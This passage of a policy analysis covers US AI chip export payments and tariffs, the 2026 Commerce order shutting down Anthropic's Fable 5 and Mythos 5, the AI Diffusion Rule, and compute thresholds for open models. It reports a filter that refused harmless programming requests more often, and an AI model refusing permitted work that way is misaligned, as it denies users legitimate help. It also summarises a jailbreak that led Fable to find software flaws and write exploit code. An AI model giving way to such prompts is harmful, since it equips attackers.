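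3. At customs, the importer pays a tariff of 25% of the chips' value. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, research and most other domestic uses.
4. If BIS grants a license, the chips go on to China. The importer can't reclaim the tariff when they leave, according to the National Law Review.

The 15% deal seems to have raised little money. McKay estimated in *NVIDIA and AMD to Give U.S. 15% of China AI‑Chip Revenue* that it could raise over $1 billion a quarter if sales returned to their earlier level, but they didn't. Nvidia's H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so a 15% share would have been at most $7.5 million. The Congressional Research Service's March 2026 analysis gives no figure for what the H200 tariff had collected.

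### License fee, tariff or export tax?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export license. In *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, Vivian Dong (2026), a lawyer at a nonprofit that brings cases about AI safety, argues that this bars the government from taking a percentage of sales, because the percentage is a fee and collecting it at customs instead of the licensing office only changes where it is paid. Thea Kendler, a former BIS official, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the authority for the 15% deal was "murky" even if it was a side agreement outside the licensing process.

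The administration's supporters can reply that the BIS rule doesn't mention money and that the tariff comes from a different law. The tariff might also apply to some chips that stay in the country, and it wouldn't apply to chips Nvidia made in the United States and sold to China. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting the fee ban, so it is hard to predict which side would win.

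The law behind the tariff, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, lets the president "adjust" imports that threaten national security. The Supreme Court has accepted that this includes charging duties. Trump's proclamation cited America's dependence on foreign chips but exempted nearly all the chips Americans use. The remaining tariff can do little to reduce that dependence, although it might encourage Nvidia to make its export chips in the United States. Dong concludes that the real purpose is to raise revenue, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax.

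Even Congress could not approve a tax on exports. The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from any state to another country. The Supreme Court has used the clause to strike down taxes on shipping documents and marine insurance for exports, because they burdened the act of exporting. But the Court allowed a general income tax on a company whose business was mostly exporting. The government may also charge exporters for a service, such as a laboratory test. But the cost of a test doesn't depend on the chip's price, so a charge of 25% of the chip's value is hard to defend as a service fee.

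Sending the chips through American customs makes this problem worse for the government. Some court decisions suggest that the Export Clause covers only goods leaving American soil, and H20s could go straight from Taiwan to China. The government required H200s to enter the United States first, which made its charge look less like a license fee and more like an export tax. The objection that the charge is a license fee still seems the stronger of the two, because Trump himself described the payment as the price of permission. He said that if he approved the sales, he wanted Huang "to pay us as a country something".

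A court may never decide any of this. Nvidia has little reason to sue, since the government could deny the licenses if it lost. Dong argues that competing chip makers, cloud companies, customers facing higher prices and some states that tax Nvidia could sue instead. In January 2026, two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware, but they asked for access to company records rather than an end to the arrangement.

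### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable had strong safeguards against helping hackers and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world.

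The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He cited a regulation on exports for military-intelligence purposes and a power to put interim controls on emerging technology, but he didn't explain which military uses he feared or what evidence he had. The letter was secret until Bloomberg published it on June 16. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the government had given the company only verbal evidence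 of a problem.

The problem was a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, had found that certain prompts made Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic and the government disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's version, as given by David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work, and that officials used the export law only after Anthropic refused either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw the model.

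Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the finding as routine defensive work. The company tested older and weaker models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit code. This is good evidence against the claim that the jailbreak exposed a uniquely dangerous ability, although Anthropic had a stake in the result. The tests do not rule out a worse jailbreak, and the company admits that no current model is likely to be completely resistant.

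On June 26 Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. According to DW, Lutnick's letter cited commitments by Anthropic to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on Fable, Mythos and future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

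### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Export law covers sending controlled technology abroad and also "releasing" it to a foreign national in the United States, which counts as an export to that person's home country. Fable's users send questions over the internet and get answers, but they never receive the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable this way is probably not a release, because the Bureau of Industry and Security has said that potential access alone doesn't reveal a technology.

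Commerce might answer that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on large numbers of its answers. In response, the essay compares this to ordinary software. The rules do not count giving a foreign national a finished program as this kind of export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and found its legal basis at least plausible. Export law defines technology broadly enough that it might cover particular answers, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon. But that theory supports controls on dangerous answers better than a ban on every foreign user. To justify the ban, the government would have to show that Fable's safeguards could not block those answers.

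The order's scope is another weakness. Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave the fear of foreign military use a factual basis. But the firm found no precedent for using a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict every foreigner. One customer, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, sued on June 23 (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Commerce lifted the order a week later.

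### Why it matters for chips

The order applied to a model rather than chips, so it is not an example of compute governance. Anthropic kept all its computing power, and its other models stayed online. The order is still relevant to compute controls because the same agency had used the same law and the same kind of private letter to stop H20 sales a year earlier. If officials can send such a letter to a model developer without warning, they can do the same to a chip maker.

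The order to Anthropic gives cloud companies a more direct reason to worry. It was based on the premise that remote use can be an export, although BIS had long said that remote use of cloud computing was not. If remote use of a model can be an export, remote use of a rented chip probably can be too. Even BIS's November rule on overseas data centers did not treat such use as an export.

The shutdown also showed that a rule aimed at foreigners can affect everyone. The 2024 proposal for cloud identity checks would have made Americans prove they weren't foreign, and Anthropic had no such proof for its users. A cloud provider whose customers include hospitals and banks could face the same choice if it suddenly had to stop serving all foreign nationals.

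### Licensing without a licensing law

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to share advanced models with the government up to 30 days before release. The executive order expressly did not authorize any mandatory license. But on June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for general release.

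Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, explicitly connected the voluntary program to export controls at a House hearing in July. When a congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models (S&P Global, 2026). A company can still decline to share its model, but it then has to consider whether it will receive a letter like Anthropic's.

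Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration reportedly finished the details of its framework in early August but did not publish them. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic matters that were still unclear, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether a developer may share a model with foreign governments. A developer can't easily plan a release, or show that officials treated it unfairly, without knowing the criteria.

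Conner's August article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its main concern is that secrecy would allow abuse, such as officials giving one political party's campaign early access to a powerful model and denying it to the other. There is no evidence that officials have done this. Conner wants Congress to give presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

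Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. The dispute is therefore mainly about who writes the rules and whether anyone outside the administration can see them.

### Security, bargaining, bad procedure or abuse

The chip payments look mostly like bargaining. An analyst told Fortune (2025) that the government had signaled in July that it would license the H20 as part of a trade truce with China, and that the 15% was an "add-on". The H20 had not become safer between April and July. Lutnick did argue that summer that selling it would help security, because weaker American chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But that argument doesn't depend on whether Nvidia pays.

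Nobody has shown that officials used the payments to punish an enemy or enrich themselves. But Congress banned license fees, so the deal could be a misuse of power even if it was ordinary bargaining. The most useful evidence would be the risk assessments that officials made before and after the August deal. If they had already cleared the H20 on security grounds, they probably added the payment opportunistically. If they had objected and the payment changed the decision, the government sold an exception to its own security rule. BIS could also show that money wasn't decisive by identifying H200 buyers it had turned down despite the 25%.

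The export order to Anthropic is harder to classify. It came during a bitter dispute with the Defense Department, which had labeled the company a "supply-chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were motivated less by fear of the model than by a desire to hurt a company they disliked.

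The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's label. In August a federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a divided appeals court in Washington found that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*), and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. Neither ruling was about the export order, which came from a different department. The California ruling makes a hostile motive for that order more believable, but doesn't prove one.

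Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Answers to several of these questions would help distinguish a security decision from retaliation.

| Evidence | If security was the motive | If retaliation was the motive | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests behind the order | Officials found a serious new danger before June 12 | Officials had no tests, or ignored reassuring ones | Kessler says the government assessed the risk, but it has not published the assessment |
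| Rival models | Similar limits on models with similar abilities | Limits on Anthropic alone | Officials reportedly planned no such orders for comparable models, but OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at their request |
| Contacts before the order | A specific warning and time to fix the flaw | No real chance to comply | Sacks says Anthropic refused a request; Anthropic says it saw only weak evidence |
| Terms for lifting it | Repairs to the safeguards | Concessions in the Pentagon dispute | A repair, plus promises about future models |

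The public evidence is at least as consistent with a real but possibly exaggerated security concern as with retaliation. Officials lifted the order after 18 days and also slowed down OpenAI, with which they had no comparable quarrel. But a government that feared a particular jailbreak had little reason to lock out the foreign employees who might help fix it. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions another possible trigger, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telephone company without White House permission.

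Poor procedure is much better documented than any motive. Kessler testified that other agencies did not review the order and did not need to. Lutnick gave no evidence in his letter, set no public standard for lifting the order and applied it to far more people than the danger he named involved. Brad Smith remarked that officials had no other regulatory tool, which may explain why they chose an export control but doesn't explain why they could not write down their reasons.

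The standoff also involved bargaining, at least by the end. Anthropic promised the government early access to new models, staff for joint work and significant computing power for testing and research. Some of these commitments built on existing cooperation, and they may well improve safety. But the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could hinder those plans. A company in that position has strong reasons to accept terms that no law requires.

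### Companies that help decide

Companies can also use licensing discretion to their advantage. Nvidia wanted to sell in China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, could negotiate with the president in person. A small cloud company that would lose customers if China got more chips had no comparable access. Huang has argued that export bans mainly help Chinese chip makers, which may be true, but the argument also serves Nvidia's commercial interests. The companies paying for licenses also have the best information about what the chips can do, so BIS can't simply refuse to listen to them.

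Amazon had conflicting interests in the Anthropic case. It develops competing models, but it also owns part of Anthropic and earns money from Anthropic's computing, so it had reasons not to want a shutdown. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House about the safeguards on Anthropic's models. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this and told the House that the order "wasn't based on a phone call." A published record of who contacted officials about a licensing decision, and what they asked for, would let outsiders judge such conflicts of interest.

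## Country quotas and the advantage of large firms

Export rules can favor large companies even when those companies don't lobby, because a company that already owns many data centers may meet the conditions for approval more easily. The clearest example is the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It would have capped most countries' imports of advanced AI chips, while letting approved cloud companies build data centers outside the caps. The Trump administration never enforced it, so its effects on competition remain predictions. But a rule in force since November 2026 treats American companies better than foreign ones in five countries.

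### Three tiers of countries

In BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the agency argued that advanced AI could bring large benefits in the hands of "validated entities operating under secure conditions". It feared that others would use the same models to develop weapons, hack computers or run mass surveillance. The rule divided the world into three tiers:

- Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based in these countries could bring chips into them almost freely.
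- Tier 2 was most of the rest of the world, including Poland, Israel, India and Singapore. Each country had a cap.
- Tier 3, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists in full, was Macau and 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. Exports of advanced chips to them remained largely blocked.

The table shows the limits for Tier 2 countries, converted at about 15,800 TPP for each H100.

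| Route into a Tier 2 country | Limit in TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National cap after an agreement with Washington | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Company approved for one country, by the end of 2027 | About 5.1 billion | 320,000 |
| Company approved worldwide | 7% of its own AI compute per country | Depends on the company |

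Under Sastry and colleagues' assumptions, 50,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 78 days. But to do this, all the buyers sharing a country's cap would have had to put their chips in one cluster.

The small-order exception let a buyer import chips without a license and without using any of the national cap. Under *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, BIS counted purchases by ultimate parent company, so a large firm couldn't multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. The buyer had to sign a certification, which the exporter sent to BIS. *New BIS License Type C75*, an official notice to exporters, adds that the exception didn't cover sales through distributors. This made it harder for small buyers to use, because they often get their servers from a local distributor when the manufacturer won't deal with them directly.

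Companies that wanted to build large data centers in Tier 2 countries could apply for trusted status as a "validated end user". A universal validated end user needed one approval to build anywhere outside Tier 3, but had to be headquartered in a Tier 1 country. It could put at most 7% of its AI compute in any one Tier 2 country and 25% in all of them together. If it was American, it also had to keep at least half in the United States. A national validated end user could be headquartered in a Tier 2 country, but needed a separate approval for each country where it wanted to build.

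### Why a hyperscaler would have found it easier

Suppose an American hyperscaler with a million H100s, an American neocloud with 20,000 and a Malaysian cloud company had each wanted to build in Malaysia. Their applications would have gone roughly as follows.

1. Both American companies could apply for universal status. The Malaysian company could apply only for national status, and would have to apply again to expand into Thailand.
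2. The 7% limit would let the hyperscaler install 70,000 H100s in Malaysia, more than the country's entire cap. The neocloud could install 1,400, which is less than any company could buy in a single year under the small-order exception.
3. The hyperscaler probably had most of its chips in the United States already. A neocloud that had chosen Malaysia for its cheap land and power would have to build at home first, at greater expense.
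4. Every applicant had to meet a demanding security standard, based on the one the US government uses for its own most sensitive unclassified cloud data. The big American cloud companies already met that standard in the clouds they run for federal agencies.
5. Applicants had to supply plans for their technology and for guarding it, accept on-site reviews and report their chip inventories twice a year. Under BIS's *Part 748*, national operators also had to report a list of their current customers, and universal operators did not.

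The last difference would have put the Malaysian company at a disadvantage, because a customer who cared about privacy could have avoided appearing on a list in Washington by renting from the American hyperscaler instead.

The 7% limit would have constrained even a very successful neocloud. CoreWeave, an American neocloud, told investors in March 2025 that it had more than 250,000 graphics processors. If they were all H100s, it could have put about 17,500 in Malaysia. To install 50,000 there, it would have needed more than 700,000 worldwide.

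The limits for foreign companies were less strict than they look, though, because very few companies in Tier 2 countries could have afforded 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. For most, the main obstacles would have been the cost of complying and the risk of depending on an approval that BIS could revoke, which might make a bank hesitate to lend a young company $1 billion for a data center. Within weeks of the rule's publication, Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) advised companies to start developing the procedures they would need to win licenses or qualify for exceptions, work that hyperscalers already had departments to do.

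### Who objected

On the day BIS issued the rule, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, called it misguided and accused the administration of trying to rig the market. Nvidia had an interest in selling more chips. The caps could also have made it more dependent on hyperscalers, several of which design their own AI chips to replace Nvidia's.

Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, had attacked the plan a week earlier as one of the most destructive rules ever to hit the American technology industry. He expected Chinese suppliers to take the lost sales. Oracle could have applied for universal status, but the 7% limit was more likely to constrain it than Amazon or Microsoft. It had a smaller fleet than either company and had announced a $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia.

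The European Commission was also unhappy. The rule put ten EU members in Tier 1 and the other 17 in Tier 2, even though the EU is a single market. Poland, a NATO member that buys large amounts of American weapons, was in Tier 2 and protested. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) called the caps unprecedented and warned that restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains. She noted that even close allies were calling for AI compute from outside the United States.

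Amazon, Google and Microsoft stood to gain the most from the rule. A Polish company that couldn't get chips under Poland's cap could have rented them from an American hyperscaler in Warsaw, whose chips didn't count toward the cap. But in February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to drop the rule's numerical limits on Tier 2 countries and keep its security standards. This is evidence against the idea that hyperscalers wrote the rule for themselves, although Microsoft could meet those standards more easily than most of its competitors.

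Anthropic supported the rule and wanted a lower limit on small orders, because smugglers could split a large purchase among many buyers. It also had a commercial interest in the rule, since limits on foreign compute would restrain foreign competitors.

### Eighteen months without a repeal

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement "in the future", according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The law firm Miller Chevalier noted in mid-2026 that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, and BIS did not formally repeal it until November of that year.

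Exporters therefore had to rely on a press release that contradicted the published law. Another law firm, Pillsbury, said they had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. A company with a large legal department could judge that risk fairly well, while a small exporter might have turned down a foreign order.

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO, Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release was a "rule". Agencies must submit their rules to Congress, which can vote to reject them. If a press release doesn't count as a rule, an agency can use one to suspend a regulation without facing that vote.

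The repeal that took effect on November 19, 2026 removed most of the 2025 rule, including a control on the learned weights of advanced AI models. But according to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the worldwide scope of its control over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. BIS can therefore still restrict sales of chips from Taiwan to almost any country, and it used that power in the same document.

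### A license for five countries

Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that buyers might pass chips on to China. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Officials also plan to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with measures such as import restrictions.

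The license requirement doesn't apply to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as exporters report the transactions. Suppose Microsoft, a Malaysian neocloud and a Japanese telephone company each want 5,000 chips for data centers in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Only Microsoft could get them without this license, though the separate remote-access control would still apply to it.

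Unlike the 2025 rule, this treatment sets no fixed cap, so a Malaysian company might be able to buy far more than before if BIS approves. However, the Japanese company could have earned universal status under the 2025 rule by meeting the security conditions. It can't earn the new exclusion by improving its security, because the exclusion is open only to American companies.

The text of the exclusion also doesn't favor large firms. An American neocloud with 2,000 chips can use it as well as Amazon can, though hyperscalers will probably benefit more because they have the money to build in several countries at once.

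One security argument for treating American companies differently is that US investigators can demand their records and prosecute their executives, which is much harder with a company in Jakarta. But nationality is a crude measure of risk. A new American company with no track record might avoid the license, while an established Singaporean operator that has passed years of audits would need one. BIS could have exempted companies that accept audits and location checks, whatever their nationality.

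Singapore responded cautiously. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson who stressed the country's "strong rule of law" and said that Singapore did not condone companies using their connection with it to evade other countries' laws. Singapore was discussing the details with American officials. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Southeast Asia's data center industry as booming. It is too early to tell how quickly BIS will decide on licenses, but if they take many months, local companies may lose customers to American competitors that can install chips right away.

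### First access for American buyers

Another way to favor domestic buyers is to give them priority when chips are scarce. The best-known proposal was the GAIN AI Act of 2025, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks (R-Indiana). Before selling advanced AI chips to China or another country of concern, a company would have had to certify that American buyers had a chance to buy them first. The Senate passed the measure as part of its defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final version in December.

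Nvidia opposed the bill, saying that it never deprived American customers in order to serve others and that the bill addressed a problem that didn't exist. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon and Microsoft supported it. They buy enormous numbers of chips, so they had the most to gain from moving Chinese competitors behind them in the queue. The bill would also have moved American startups ahead of Chinese buyers, but it would not have given them priority over Amazon.

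The conditions that BIS (2026) set for H200 sales to China already include a weaker form of first access. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters have to show that the chips are available in the United States and that the exports won't hurt American supply. The rule also caps the volume a company can send to China at half of what it sells to American customers.

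On November 30, 2026, under the heading "Supporting America First-and-Best Supply", Nvidia said it had always supported "first and best access to leading U.S. chips" for customers in the United States and allied countries. This is consistent with its 2025 claim that it already served Americans first. But Nvidia had opposed a legal duty to do so, and customers can't easily enforce a voluntary policy. The statement didn't explain how Nvidia would rank two American customers who wanted the same chips, or which countries counted as allies. The choice of countries can matter a lot. The 2025 tiers, for example, left out Poland and Israel.

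### Who owns the chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, covers 500 large AI computing systems. About 75% of the computing power in the data was in the United States and 15% was in China. The share held by companies, rather than governments or universities, rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The exact shares are uncertain because the data covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity and Chinese owners are especially secretive.

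Counting data centers by location understates American control, because American companies own data centers in many other countries. In June 2025 the New York Times reported University of Oxford findings that American and Chinese companies operated over 90% of the data centers that other organizations use for AI work, and that only 32 countries had such data centers.

Ownership by firm is harder to measure because companies don't publish complete figures. Nvidia told investors in early 2025 that large cloud companies accounted for about half of its data center revenue. That excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so large cloud companies probably own a higher share of all AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that a few American technology companies owned more than half of the world's AI compute, with Google the largest.

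### How much of this came from controls

Most of the concentration among companies comes from high costs rather than export rules. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputer was roughly doubling every year. The largest in their data, built by Elon Musk's xAI in Memphis, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and needed as much power as 250,000 households. The few organizations that can pay that much also get better prices, sign electricity contracts years ahead and spread the cost of their engineers over more customers.

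The timing also points to cost and scale. The hyperscalers dominated cloud computing well before the AI chip controls of October 2022. The AI Diffusion Rule cannot have had much effect on the 2025 ownership figures, because nobody had to comply with it, though some companies may have changed their plans in the four months before BIS abandoned it. The five-country requirement came too late to affect any of the figures.

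Controls have probably had more effect on the distribution among countries. As intended, they kept Chinese companies from buying the best American chips, and it is reasonable to think China would otherwise have had more than 15%. Egan explicitly wants to keep the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies while providing less powerful computing to other partners. People who share that aim will see concentration among countries as a success, but the aim doesn't require concentration among three or four firms.

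Licensing might make it harder for new companies to compete. CoreWeave and xAI both became major owners of AI compute within a few years in the United States, where they needed money and electricity but no import license. A similar company in Thailand would now also need permission from the US government. Even if BIS eventually granted every application, the company could lose its customers during a long wait, because AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear.

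### The case for a few large operators

Some defenders of tight controls would accept this drawback. Inspectors can visit ten companies more often than 300, and a hyperscaler can afford guards, security engineers and staff who vet customers. Inspection and security matter most at data centers that hold the weights of advanced models. C4ADS traced smuggling routes through middlemen and university purchases, which also lends some support to this view.

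I think this is a good argument for strict security standards but a poor one for the 7% limit or the American exclusion. An inspector can't tell how well a company guards its chips from the percentage it keeps in Malaysia. Large companies also make serious mistakes. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's cloud email service and read the messages of senior US officials. A US government review board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and called its security culture inadequate. A breach at a large company can also expose far more customers than one at a small operator.

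Removing the quotas, as critics want, doesn't give small companies much more power. When chips are scarce and no rule decides who gets them, Nvidia does, and it has a strong incentive to favor its largest customers. Egan reports that the administration's May 2025 deal with the United Arab Emirates, for example, would let the country import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, ten times the number of H100s that the abandoned rule's basic cap would have allowed over three years. Reuters reported that a draft of the deal reserved only a fifth of the chips for the Emirati company G42, with the rest going to American companies building data centers there.

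Regulators could reduce large firms' advantage without lowering security. They could certify a building once and let several small operators install chips in it, so that each wouldn't need its own guards and audits. They could also scale reporting duties to the number of chips and set a deadline for license decisions. BIS already collects most of the information needed to judge whether the five-country requirement favors incumbents. If it published approval rates and waiting times by applicant size and nationality, a Malaysian neocloud could find out whether companies like it wait longer than others.

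## Effects on open models and university research

Unlike a Malaysian neocloud, university laboratories and groups that give their AI models away usually don't have paying customers who can cover the cost of paperwork. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Its developer can't recall it or see who uses it, so a law that holds developers responsible for later uses is much harder to meet with an open release than with a chatbot. Most laws aimed at AI developers apply only above a compute threshold, so their effect on these groups depends largely on how much computing the groups do.

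### How much computing a project needs

For an ordinary language model, a good rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Correcting the parameters afterward takes roughly twice as much work, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and only that fraction counts. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

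Someone who knows the hardware but not the model can estimate the number of operations from chip-hours instead, as a cloud provider does. Suppose a university laboratory runs 16 H100s for 30 days at 40% of their top speed. The total is 16 chips × 990 trillion operations per second × 0.4 × 2.59 million seconds, or about 1.6 × 10^22 operations. The table compares this with two much larger projects, assuming the same 40% and an illustrative rental price of $3 per chip-hour.

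| Project | Operations | H100 hours | Rental cost | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s for 30 days | 1.6 × 10^22 | 11,520 | $35,000 | 0.16% |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.4 million | $13 million | 63% |
| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | 27 million | $80 million | 380% |

The last two rows match real open-weight models. Meta's Llama 3 70B and Apertus, which the Swiss public universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released in September 2025, both have 70 billion parameters and were trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The largest project in the table is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

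The laboratory with 16 chips would need about 50 years to reach 10^25 operations and about 500 years to reach 10^26. Even with 1,000 H100s, it would need most of a year to reach 10^25.

### The lines now in force

*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell, compares the main American thresholds with the EU's. KPMG lists when the state laws take effect. The table also includes measures that governments have dropped.

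| Measure | Threshold (operations) | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" models | 10^25 | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Biden's 2023 executive order | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights | 10^26 | Never enforced; repealed in November 2026 |
| Trump's June 2026 executive order | None | Voluntary; the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers |
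| California's SB 1047 | 10^26, plus a cost test | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 | Signed in July 2026; safety frameworks and audits due from January 2028 |

None of the American thresholds would cover any of the three projects above. The state laws also impose their heaviest duties only on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, a developer that exceeds only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report, while a large developer must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Illinois will require large developers to pay for an independent audit every year.

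A revenue test doesn't always separate companies from universities, since some large universities take in several billion dollars a year. If one of them trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, it might count as a large developer in California. New York's legislature anticipated this, and the bill it passed in June 2025 exempted accredited colleges doing academic research.

American export law has mostly not restricted open models, because it generally doesn't cover published information. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licenses to export the weights of some closed models, but it exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open one.

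### Where the EU's open-source exemption ends

Europe also has a much lower threshold. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said it would generally treat a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it could generate text, images or video. The laboratory with 16 H100s could cross that threshold in about six months.

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It exempts open-source developers only from the documentation. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design, and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The guidelines exclude licenses that allow only research or that require very large users to get separate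 permission. Llama's license has the second restriction, so Meta probably can't use the exemption.

The exemption ends at 10^25 operations, where the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Even if the weights are public, the developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Some of these duties fit open models badly. A company with a chatbot can add a filter after an incident, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch to it. But testing before release matters more for an open model, because nobody can withdraw it afterwards.

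The Act also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. A university may not be able to rely on this exclusion if it publishes a model's weights for companies to build products with.

Most academics modify existing models rather than train their own. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and even then the duties cover only the changes. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which would take 16 H100s more than 60 years. Nearly all academic fine-tuning therefore falls below the threshold.

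California's law is less clear about this. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count of operations includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. On a literal reading, a graduate student who briefly fine-tuned an open-weight model already above 10^26 operations would have produced a frontier model, and the student's university might have to publish a transparency report before releasing it. That would be a minor burden, and regulators may well reject this reading, but a rule like Europe's would remove the ambiguity.

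There is some evidence that European regulation has reduced users' access to open models, but it concerns privacy law rather than compute thresholds. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next image-capable models in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Its dispute with European regulators at the time was mainly about using people's posts as training data.

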